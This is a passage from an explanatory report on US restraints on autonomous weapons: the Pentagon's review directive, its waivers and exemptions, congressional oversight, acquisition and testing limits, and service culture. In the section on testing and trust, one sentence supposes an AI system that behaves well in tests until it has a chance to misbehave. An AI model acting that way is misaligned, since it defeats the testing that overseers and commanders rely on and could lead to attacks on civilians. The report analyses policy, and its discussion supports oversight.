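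The Department of Defense then requires "verification and validation", which means checking that the hardware and software meet their specification and that they do the job in practice. It also requires trials in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. For our drone, the trials should include crews who hide their howitzers under netting, build wooden decoys and broadcast false navigation signals. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour, try to hack the system, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

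These standards are demanding, but they leave a lot to the testers' judgement. The directive sets no pass mark, such as a maximum rate of attacks on tractors. In its definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and does not mean never attacking anything. That is reasonable for a weapon, but somebody has to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

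The Army must get a second approval before fielding the drone, which means letting troops use it in real operations. The policy chief and the Vice Chairman review it again, but the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research chief. They look for evidence, whereas the earlier review accepted plans. Tests must have assessed how the drone performs under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct bad behaviour fast enough. Training and doctrine must be ready, the legal review must be complete, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the battlefield or the data that could make the drone fail.

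With both approvals, the drone can go to a combatant commander. The commander's staff could not switch it to attacking supply lorries just by changing a setting, because the reviewers approved it only for attacking howitzers.

### When a change requires new tests or a new review

Software changes constantly, and any changes made after the initial operational tests must go through suitable testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. A change that gives the weapon a new "operating state", roughly a new mode of behaviour, requires tests of that state. A change to how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole weapon again. The Congressional Research Service reads these rules as covering changes that come from machine learning.

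A new senior review is necessary when the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Applied to the howitzer hunter, the rules would probably work out like this:

| Change to the drone | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A software update that improves battery life | Tests that the safety features still work |
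| Retraining on pictures of howitzers under a new kind of netting | New tests; a new senior review only if the algorithm or countermeasures differ substantially |
| A new mode in which drones share targets with each other | Tests of the new mode, perhaps of the whole system, and quite possibly a new senior review |
| Permission to attack lorries, or to hunt inside a city | A new senior review before development and another before fielding, unless the original approval was broad enough |

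This partly addresses the worry that militaries might give away authority through a series of small steps. Officials are supposed to compare the changed weapon with the one that the senior reviewers approved, not just with the previous version, so ten modest updates could add up to a substantial difference and trigger a new review. For this to work, someone in the programme has to track the cumulative change and be willing to report it, even though doing so will lead to another round of approvals. A service can also avoid new reviews by asking for a broad approval at the start.

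### How officials can loosen the rules without repealing them

The plainest way is to waive the senior reviews. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in them may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver can remove both approvals and the checks that go with them, but the military would still have to test the weapon, review its legality, design it to allow for human judgment and follow the law of armed conflict. Waiving the reviews for the howitzer hunter could therefore get it to the front sooner, but would not make it lawful to send it out untested.

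Exemptions attract less attention because they need no waiver. Under the directive, the services are responsible for submitting weapons that require review. Someone is expected to document the finding that a weapon is exempt, and the working group will advise a service that asks. In practice, this probably leaves the initial judgment about whether a weapon is exempt with the organisation that wants it.

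That judgment can be difficult. Some missiles find their target only after launch, and the directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will see only the targets the operator selected. The classification depends on how people use the missile as well as on its design. By the same reasoning, the howitzer hunter could count as semi-autonomous if the Army described it as a weapon for attacking a known battery and gave it a small search area. Just Security argues for updating the definitions, and the drone swarm that searches for scattered tanks shows how easily a weapon approved under one description can end up doing something else.

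The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could also come to cover more fighting. Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed ships, it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. It covers very little when a navy has only a few uncrewed boats. If much of the fleet were uncrewed, a large share of its fighting might count as defence of uncrewed vessels, and supervised autonomous weapons could do that fighting without a senior review.

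Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, raised several of these concerns when it reviewed the original directive in 2013. It welcomed the policy as a temporary restraint, but objected to its ambiguous terms, to the power of senior officials to override it, and to testing requirements that might prove unworkable. The government has answered critics of such weapons partly by saying that flexibility is deliberate, as in its 2018 paper on "appropriate". In another paper that year, it argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may be true, and it is a good reason to approve some autonomous weapons, but it is a weaker reason to let officials skip the review that would establish whether a particular weapon should be approved.

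### Whether any weapon has been through the senior review

No weapon is publicly known to have passed the senior review, failed it or received a waiver. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the revised directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed that the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

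This silence has several possible explanations. Reviewers may have approved weapons in secret, services may have submitted very few, or programmes may have kept a human selecting the targets to avoid the review. If the last explanation is right, the directive has restrained the military even without reviewers rejecting anything. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, so the directive is poor evidence for the sceptics. Better evidence would be a useful weapon that the reviewers turned down.

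Congress should know more than the public about these approvals, because the defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. An act from the previous year requires the Secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons.

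The fiscal 2026 act added a duty to report waivers. Its text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces, gives the Secretary 30 days after issuing a waiver to tell the committees why it was issued, which weapon it covers, and roughly how long it will last. The duty also applies to any successor to the directive, so renaming the policy would not avoid it. But Congress cannot veto a waiver, and a short war could end before it learns of one. The duty also doesn't apply when a service decides that its weapon is exempt, because no waiver is issued.

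### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*. It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision.

The deadline fell on 3 September. As of early December 2026, neither a revised directive nor an official account of what it would change appears to be public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it. In the second case, it would have to notify Congress but not the public. The 2023 text remains the best available guide to the rules.

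The memorandum gives some idea of what the President wants, although it points in two directions. It complains that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A reader could easily take the senior review to be one of those barriers. It also calls for AI systems that are reliable and controllable, and wants the new directive to ensure that they respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of "individuals". On its face, that leaves no place in the chain for a machine. It does not stop those individuals from authorising a machine to attack. (The memorandum also seeks to prevent companies from disabling AI that the military relies on, a subject of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.)

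People who know the policy disagree about how worrying the revision is. NOTUS reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking what changes were under consideration, and had not received an answer when it published. Gallego feared that taking humans out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less concerned because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law. His confidence is plausible for weapons that fail visibly, since soldiers dislike equipment that might kill them, but it is harder to rely on for an AI system that works very well before it fails.

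### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed to do much of what Horowitz suggested. Its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it approved by 18 votes to 9 according to Breaking Defense (2026), would write the requirement for appropriate human judgment and the existing review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out the main additions. The systems would have to:

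- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The bill would also create a repository for reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate bill that would forbid using AI in choosing nuclear targets, but this bill does not include that ban.

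The howitzer hunter would have the most trouble with the supervision requirement. A drone with a radio link and an abort button would seem to "allow for" supervision, but the Army wants this one because it can continue when jamming cuts the link. If lawmakers meant that supervision must work throughout the attack, the bill would rule out the drone's most valuable feature. If the abort button only has to work when there is no jamming, the bill would change little. NOTUS points out that the committee also has not settled what appropriate judgment means.

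The target records could matter more than the supervision clause. After a bad strike, investigators could look at what the weapon had detected and why it attacked, which would make it harder for everyone involved to blame a machine nobody could explain. But the draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work, and the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

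None of this seems to have become law. The committee reported the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 15 June. Democrats blocked it on 14 July in protest at the handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The last Senate action listed by BillTrack50 (2026) is the 23 July withdrawal of a motion to take up the bill. Lobbyists were still writing to both chambers' armed services committees in October, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

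The same bill would create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems, which the Pentagon is already setting up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo in which the officials responsible wrote that the Secretary can delegate the authorities already available if Congress does not pass the legislation.

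### A barrier or a route

The directive mostly sets out how to get a weapon approved, and officials who work on robotic weapons seem to have come to see it that way. The 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added the working group and a flowchart. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision was helpful because it clarified the process without adding major new limits. A clear process shows programme managers which signatures to collect, when they might otherwise wrongly suspect that the weapon is illegal.

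The route is still demanding. A service must test its weapon against a clever enemy, explain what the weapon will do when things go wrong, and persuade three senior officials who may have no stake in the programme. A badly designed weapon might well fail, and an ambitious one might get approval only for a small area and a short list of targets. This supports the sceptical argument's claim that militaries do not hand over authority casually.

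The directive is weaker evidence that militaries would refuse to hand over authority at all. Reviewers approve weapons one system at a time, and no rule in the directive limits the total authority that a military may give to machines. The Defense Department can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. At each stage of review, two of the three required approvals come from under secretaries, who are political appointees, so a president could make the review more permissive by replacing reviewers.

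## Slow and cautious weapons buying and testing

Even after sympathetic reviewers let a service develop an autonomous weapon, the service must still find the money, get the weapon built and show that it works. In the United States this often takes many years, and sceptics count the delay as a separate restraint. Unlike the law and the directive, it doesn't depend on anyone's view of machines using force, since a new crewed helicopter goes through much the same process as a new autonomous drone.

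### Why buyers avoid risk

Traditionally, a US military service began buying a weapon by writing down what it needed and how well the weapon had to perform. A joint process known as JCIDS then checked these requirements against the needs of the other services, and a company built the weapon to meet them. This process works tolerably for warships but badly for AI, because the software improves within weeks and nobody can specify years ahead what it will be able to do.

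The Pentagon starts preparing each budget about two years before it can spend the money, and Congress votes separate funds for research and for procurement. The fiscal 2027 request included $343.7 billion for research, development and testing and $413.1 billion for procurement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Because the funds are separate, a programme manager whose prototype does well can't use spare research money to buy a thousand copies. Someone must have requested procurement money before the prototype flew, or must get permission to move funds. People in the industry call the wait between prototype and purchase the "valley of death", because small companies can run out of cash during it.

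Congress often makes the wait longer. When it misses its budget deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, which mostly continues the previous year's spending and generally bars new programmes. The armed forces spent all of fiscal 2025 under one, for the first time in their history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Lawmakers also resist retiring existing equipment. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drone and put the money into one better suited to electronic warfare, but Steckler reports that the appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked the change.

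Congress can also be hard on new ideas. Jack Shanahan, the general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wanted room to experiment, but a House subcommittee wanted him to account for his request line by line. He told Steckler that he left the meeting feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes".

The people who run programmes have good reason to be careful. An official who buys a drone that crashes may face an investigation and an angry hearing. An official who asks for another year of tests will probably face neither, since it is hard to say which soldiers suffered for lack of the drone. Steckler describes how each failure or cost overrun encouraged new rules, until the system rewarded compliance above everything else. The Pentagon's current leaders share this diagnosis. Owen West, who advises the department on small drones, quoted Defense Secretary Hegseth to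 senators in March 2026: "our major risk here is risk aversion". (The exchange is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).)

All this caution is about money, schedules and blame. A buyer who fears a failed programme may have no objection to a machine choosing targets, provided it arrives on budget and passes its tests.

### Why a learning system is harder to test than a missile

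US law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. Testing is expensive even for familiar technology. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that it takes 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. Testing can also be slow. The Army's THAAD missile defence system went under contract in 1992 and began tests in 1995. It entered service in 2008, after years of failures that its manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control.

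But engineers understand a missile's physics well enough to learn a lot from each test. If its motor works at −20°C and at 40°C, they have good reason to expect it to work at 10°C. They have much less reason to expect such regularity from a neural network that recognises vehicles. It might find a tank in sunshine and in snow, but miss the same tank under an odd pattern of mud. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, tricks that few testers would have thought to try.

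The number of possible situations also grows very quickly with the number of features that matter. If ten features of a battlefield matter to a drone, such as light, smoke and camouflage, and each can take three values, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. The enemy will be looking for a feature outside those ten.

Rare errors are a problem even if the testers somehow get the conditions right. If a weapon makes a serious mistake with probability p in each attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n trials is

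(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that a drone's rate of serious mistakes is below a limit p, testers need roughly 3/p trials without such a mistake. Showing that it errs in fewer than one attack in a thousand would take about 3,000 realistic trials with no serious mistakes. The same calculation applies to missiles, but their testers can use physics to predict how a missile will perform in conditions they haven't tested. Drone testers can add simulations, which are useful but cover only the situations that someone thought to simulate.

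The results of those 3,000 trials would also apply only to the version of the software tested. Engineers who retrain a model to fix one fault can create another. Steckler gives the example of autonomous cars that, after training on crash data, learned to swerve so violently to avoid accidents that they caused more. Moving a model from the laboratory to a drone also changes the results, since the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

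Testers can relax some testing requirements for cheap, expendable drones under a pilot's control, because troops quickly find out whether these work and throw away the ones that don't. Relaxing the requirements is much harder to justify for a weapon that picks its own targets, because the first sign of a fault might be an attack on a civilian bus.

### Two slow programmes and a fast one

Steckler uses the Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for surveillance and help with targeting, to show that fast contracting doesn't remove the need for testing. Commanders submitted an urgent request in 2011, the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later, which is about as fast as the system allows. But it was not cleared for operations until 2019, after six more years of development and assessments of its performance and safety. Accidents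 in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it. The accidents suggest that the testers' caution was reasonable, even though commanders had to wait eight years for an aircraft they had requested urgently.

The Pentagon's Replicator initiative was meant to avoid such delays. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, promising thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to help keep pace with China. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that its funding was uncertain and its details vague, but that people expected it to force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough for weapons.

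By the deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, small munitions that circle until their operator picks a target. A Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, while most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost under $1,000.

Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed the way the Pentagon had set it up. Hicks had decided against a separate budget, hoping to avoid new bureaucracy, so the money came from the services, which then insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of officers from each service chose the drones, and some of them may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Two offices managed the Switchblade, one as an aircraft and the other as a munition.

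Officials have an obvious interest in blaming organisational structure for Replicator's shortfall, and Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing. But the reasons given don't include officers' reluctance to give machines authority, or the hard decisions about trustworthy AI that people had expected from the programme.

LUCAS is the best recent evidence that the Pentagon can move fast. It is a one-way attack drone, meaning it flies into its target and explodes, and its makers reverse-engineered it from Iran's Shahed-136. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025. At the Senate hearing on 5 March 2026, the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, said American forces had first used it in combat a few days earlier, against Iran.

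LUCAS was easier than the MQ-8C because its designers were copying a weapon with a long combat record, nobody needed to get it home safely, and it was cheap enough to lose. A basic Shahed also flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, which is far simpler to test than searching for a target. The contract came through APFIT, a programme that has sped up purchases of new technology since 2022, so the fast route predates the current reforms. LUCAS is evidence that American buying is not always slow, but it is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon could buy a weapon that has broad discretion as quickly.

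### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has since tried to make fast weapons buying normal. It abolished JCIDS and replaced its Program Executive Offices, which had split up the work on the Switchblade, with Portfolio Acquisition Executives, who each control a whole family of related weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to create a single manager for unmanned systems.

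The new approach is clearest in Drone Dominance, a programme to buy small attack drones. Its manager, Travis Metz, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department would no longer buy them based on "paper requirements". The department invited 25 companies to a competition at Fort Benning, where military operators flew the drones and scored them. The winners would share orders for 30,000 drones over the next five months. Metz hoped that publishing quantities and prices in advance would help companies get from prototype to production.

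The operators scored the drones on ease of use and lethality. These criteria are sensible when a soldier steers the drone into its target, but for a drone that found its own targets, they would not cover the most important question, which is what else it might attack. The top scorer in the first round came from a Ukrainian company that makes drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, so at least in that round, the new fast process favoured a weapon controlled by a person.

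The record of past reforms gives some reason to doubt that these will transform the rest of the system. An Army report in 2011 reviewed attempts at acquisition reform from 1960 to 2009 and found that study after study had made similar recommendations, with only minor improvements as a result. Putting one office in charge doesn't guarantee success either. A single joint office has run the F-35 fighter program since 2001, and the program has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. Steckler also worries that companies won't know what the military needs without JCIDS, and that the department has lost about 8% of its civilian workforce while asking those who remain to do more.

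The deepest cuts fell on testing. In May 2025 a Pentagon memorandum cut the operational testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%, according to Steckler. (The administration's request for a two-thirds budget cut, mentioned earlier, is a separate figure.) The services run most of the tests, and this office checks them independently. The law still requires testing, and the directive's requirements for autonomous weapons still apply. With about a quarter of its staff, the office can either take longer over each weapon, which would strengthen the restraint, or examine it less closely, which would weaken it. An administration that wants AI in the field quickly is more likely to accept less thorough testing.

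### What Congress has approved

The administration's fiscal 2027 request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that replaced Replicator. Task & Purpose reports that the group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, which would make the request about 240 times as large. The comparison is a bit misleading, because a Pentagon official said the new figure combines all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance. Even so, the administration is trying to buy autonomous systems on a far larger scale than Replicator did.

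Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the ordinary annual request. The administration wants the rest through reconciliation, an unusual procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. The Pentagon's budget chief said the department had used this route for one-time increases and for more flexibility over when to spend the money.

| Stage | Money for the autonomy group |
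|---|---|
| Administration's request | $1.0 billion in the annual budget, plus $53.6 billion through reconciliation |
| Defence policy bill passed by the House | $1.0 billion |
| Policy bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee | $1.0 billion |
| Spending bill from the House Appropriations Committee | $1.0 billion |
| Draft spending bill from Senate appropriators, November | An additional $3 billion |
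| Full-year funding enacted by early December | None |

The group gets its money from the spending bills, since the policy bills only authorise spending. The Senate's draft spending bill would give it the most. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the extra $3 billion is meant to include more of this work in the ordinary budget. It would probably bring the group's total to about $4 billion, roughly eighteen times its 2026 figure and about 7% of what the administration wants.

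The rest looks unlikely to arrive soon. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion reconciliation bill for defence is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The government is running on stopgap funding that expires on 11 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would also hold back some of the group's funds until the Pentagon submits overdue reports to Congress.

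Congress may prefer a different way of paying. The Senate appropriators complain in their explanatory statement about the "lagging pace of acquisitions" and argue that one-time money makes it worse because companies won't build factories without steady orders. They note that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier round of reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The Pentagon also has ways around a refusal by Congress. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the department would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

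### From slow buying to withheld authority

The record supports the sceptics' claim that American forces acquire new weapons slowly, with a few exceptions. But the conclusion that they will therefore withhold authority from AI rests on the doubtful assumptions that militaries acquire AI the way they acquire helicopters, and that they can give a machine more authority only by buying a new one.

Software can quickly reach a headquarters that already has the computers, networks and staff to run it. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By the following spring, Anthropic said its models were being used across the department for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The LUCAS drone went from contract to combat in a similar period, which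 observers rightly consider very fast for a weapon.

Budgets can slow software too. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported an official's complaint that this had happened to the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting project. Steckler also expects software to run into technical limits and institutional inertia. But software needs no factory, and a supplier can replace one version with a better one without shipping anything.

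A military can also give more authority to systems it already owns. For example, a headquarters might use software that recommends targets, with two analysts spending ten minutes checking each recommendation in peacetime. In a crisis, the commander could order one analyst to spend one minute on each. The software would then have much more authority in practice, without a new contract, budget or test, and possibly without the purchasing office knowing.

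Weapons are somewhat better protected, because the directive limits such changes. But once the military has a drone, slow buying adds no further barrier to changing it. Upgrades can also be cheap. Steckler reports that a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells AI guidance modules for $300 a drone. If American drones prove as easy to upgrade, many that the Pentagon is buying for human pilots could later do more on their own.

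Slow buying limits the number of weapons an AI could be given authority over, which reduces the harm a broad grant of authority could do while the arsenal stays small. An AI that assigned targets to fifty drones could do terrible damage but could not hold off an army, though it might be able to with fifty thousand.

### Whether poor testing makes commanders hold back

Sceptics can reply that buying and testing affect authority indirectly, through trust. If the Pentagon hurries weapons past its testers, commanders will have less reason to trust them and will leave them switched off or in storage. Steckler makes a similar argument, warning that gutting the testing office could discourage adoption.

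A defence official told Steckler that during the Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of a warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. Because this was software, the delay came from the captain's doubts rather than from slow weapons buying. Steckler attributes the captain's distrust to a lack of doctrine and training, but too little testing could plausibly have the same effect.

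This is only one anecdote about a delay. The captain was also making a decision in which a software fault might have killed everyone aboard the ship, including the captain. An officer far from the front has less personal reason to be careful when deciding whether to rely on a targeting system whose mistakes would kill strangers.

Commanders also learn to trust equipment by using it, and this can mislead them about rare failures. Suppose a weapon makes a disastrous mistake in one attack out of 500. A unit that uses it 100 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no such mistake. If it sees none, its officers would sincerely report that the weapon works. A good testing programme is one of the few ways to find the problem before the unit does. Even good tests could miss the danger in an AI system that behaved well until it had an opportunity to misbehave.

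The cuts to testing will probably affect commanders differently. Cautious ones will want more evidence and use the weapon less. Eager ones, or those under pressure from above, will have fewer bad test results to discourage them. An officer who wants to refuse to use the weapon has a much stronger case with a report showing that it attacks ambulances than with a general feeling of unease, and a smaller testing office will probably produce fewer such reports.

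## Service culture and officers' careers

Even a weapon that performs very well in tests can be unwelcome. In a force centred on pilots, a drone that flies itself takes away the work pilots joined to do, and officers who agree to run it may stop getting promoted. The first problem is one of culture, which is a service's shared view of what it is for and what counts as honourable work in it. The second is one of career interest, which is what an officer stands to gain or lose in promotion, pay and command. These are separate restraints, though people often call both "military culture".

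Service culture and career interests can conflict in the same officer. A young captain might believe that drones will win the next war and still avoid a drone squadron, because fighter pilots become generals. A colonel who retires next month has no career left to protect but may still oppose drones because of the service's culture. The difference affects how long resistance would last, since a government can rewrite promotion rules within a year or two but can't order officers to change what they admire.

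### Four theories of why militaries change

Carl Builder, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Masks of War* (1989) that each American service has a distinctive personality that helps predict what it will want. He described the Air Force as devoted to flying and flying machines, and inclined to treat anything that harmed them as an obstacle. Zimmerman, Jackson and colleagues revisited the subject in *Movement and Maneuver* (2019) and found that the personalities had survived, though they had slowly evolved. Builder's theory implies that a service will welcome AI that helps it do the work it loves, such as software that finds targets for an air force's jets, but resist AI that takes over that work, such as software that flies the jets.

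In a 1984 book about British, French and German doctrine between the world wars, Barry Posen argued that armed forces seldom change much without outside pressure. Griffin notes in *Military Innovation Studies* (2017) that scholars often call Posen the father of the field because of this book. In Posen's account, civilian leaders who fear a foreign threat demand new ways of fighting. They lack the expertise to design these, so they rely on "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with them. If he is right, military reluctance about AI will last until civilian leaders feel threatened enough to demand change and find officers willing to help them.

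Stephen Rosen looked for the cause inside the services. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), he found that major change happens when senior officers redefine how their service will fight and also open paths to promotion for young officers who practise the new way. Those young officers then need time to become senior, so the change can take decades. Rosen's theory suggests paying less attention to speeches about AI than to whether the people who run it make colonel. (He also thought wartime a poor time for innovation on this scale, a claim that Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) questions.)

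Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, considers how expensive and how disruptive a new way of fighting would be for a military to adopt. The disruption is worst when the change affects what the organisation sees as its critical task or lowers the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots. His example, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but, because it was the world's best at using battleships, saw the carrier's aircraft as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield.

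Horowitz warns that his theory needs adapting for AI, which he compares to electricity because it has so many uses. One would therefore expect a military to adopt AI quickly in some offices and barely at all in others. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues that the American gap in adapting to military AI is institutional rather than technological.

Builder and Horowitz mostly agree about what a service will resist. Posen and Rosen disagree about who can overcome that resistance. None of the four theories is really about authority to use force, so slow adoption supports the sceptical argument only if the same reasons make officers unwilling to delegate that authority to AI.

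### Apaches and Shadows

The US Army spent nearly twenty years trying to get helicopters and drones to fight together. Steckler (2026), in *Army Aviation’s Wasted Decade*, recounts the effort, drawing partly on his own service in one of the squadrons involved.

In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade paired Apache attack helicopters with a task force that flew armed and unarmed drones, to hunt roadside bombs and important enemy figures. The soldiers modified the drones as they went, for example to relay radio messages where ground towers couldn't reach. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, told Steckler that the pairing raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%, counting a mission as successful if it killed the enemy without American casualties. Ball was judging his own unit, so the figure may be generous, but the Army clearly had something worth building on.

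The Army's next move fits Builder's theory well. From 2014 it put Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones in the same squadrons, mainly to fill a gap left by a retiring scout helicopter. The unarmed Shadow was there to scout and mark targets for the Apaches to shoot, much as the Royal Navy's first carrier aircraft were supposed to help the battleships. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way said the aim was to give Shadow operators a "gun pilot mentality". In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, dismissed the idea of investing in more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

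The drone crews also had lower status. Officers with degrees and flight training led the helicopter platoons, and experienced warrant officers flew the aircraft. Enlisted soldiers operated the Shadows for less pay and also had to do menial chores. The warrant officers who led them didn't need experience operating drones.

By most accounts the pairing failed. The Shadow was as loud as a lawnmower, needed a solid runway and couldn't fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely. Some squadrons left their Shadows at home when they deployed to the Middle East. The Army ended the effort in 2025 after spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

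Steckler puts much of the blame on culture, but he also describes many ordinary engineering problems, including badly placed antennas and Apache crews who already had too much to do. A better drone might have won the pilots over, though the Army might have bought one if it had been less attached to pilots. Jim Lollar, a former operator, told Steckler that infantry units had seen the Shadow as a "valued asset" while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". This was partly because the infantry asked less of the drone, but it also didn't compete with anything the infantry was proud of doing.

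Nobody in this case proposed letting the Shadow make decisions. People flew it, and other people fired the Apaches' missiles. A sceptic could argue that an army this slow to work with a remote-controlled aircraft would be even slower to trust an autonomous one. But the aviators may have been defending helicopters and had no strong feelings about machines making decisions.

### Nearly the same drone in two services

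A comparison of two drones helps to separate those explanations. In *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution*, Paul Scharre (2014), a former Army Ranger who had worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, compared the Army's Gray Eagle with the Air Force's Predator. He found that the services used them very differently, though a layperson could hardly tell them apart.

| | Army Gray Eagle | Air Force Predator |
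|---|---|---|
| Who flew it | Enlisted soldiers | Officers |
| How they controlled it | Directed it from a console, with automatic take-off and landing | Flew it with a joystick from a mock cockpit |
| Where they worked | In the war zone | Mostly in the United States |
| One person controlling several aircraft | Accepted, with a two-aircraft control station due the next year | Resisted |
| Flying missions from home | Resisted | Accepted |

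The Army let the machine do more of the flying than the Air Force did, because few soldiers define themselves by flying. If officers disliked automation as such, both services should have resisted it. Going to war is central to how soldiers see themselves, so the Army kept sending its drone operators overseas even after an internal study in 2011 confirmed that remote operations were more efficient. It also feared that the Air Force would take over its drones if it used them the same way. The Army was much less receptive to robots in ground combat, its core business, and even had a policy against using unmanned vehicles to evacuate casualties.

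The comparison also suggests a limit to Posen's theory. In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million towards better technology for controlling several aircraft at once. Four years later, according to Scharre, the Air Force had not complied and had no funded plan to develop the technology. Gates had the authority and the money but apparently too few allies in the Air Force.

### The carrier drone that became a tanker

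The Navy's record is harder to interpret. In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental jet drone from Northrop Grumman, landed by itself on an aircraft carrier. The Navy planned to follow it with a carrier drone for surveillance and attack, then spent years arguing with Congress about how stealthy and well armed that drone should be. In 2015 Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, pressed for one that could strike deep inside defended territory. In early 2016 the Navy decided to build a drone that would refuel other aircraft instead. Boeing won the contract in 2018 for this tanker, now called the MQ-25 Stingray.

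Horowitz's theory would predict this result, because a tanker takes over a chore that naval aviators dislike and leaves the attacking to them. But the Navy also had practical reasons. Its fighters were spending a substantial share of their flights refuelling one another, and a drone tanker would free them to fight. A tanker was also simpler to build than a stealthy bomber. The decision would have made some sense whatever the pilots preferred, and the public record doesn't show how much their preferences counted.

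Whatever the motive, the Navy kept a machine away from the use of force by choosing a drone that cannot attack anyone. But naval officers have for decades accepted the Phalanx, a gun that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and no aviator's standing ever depended on doing that job by hand.

### Drone crews' promotions and medals

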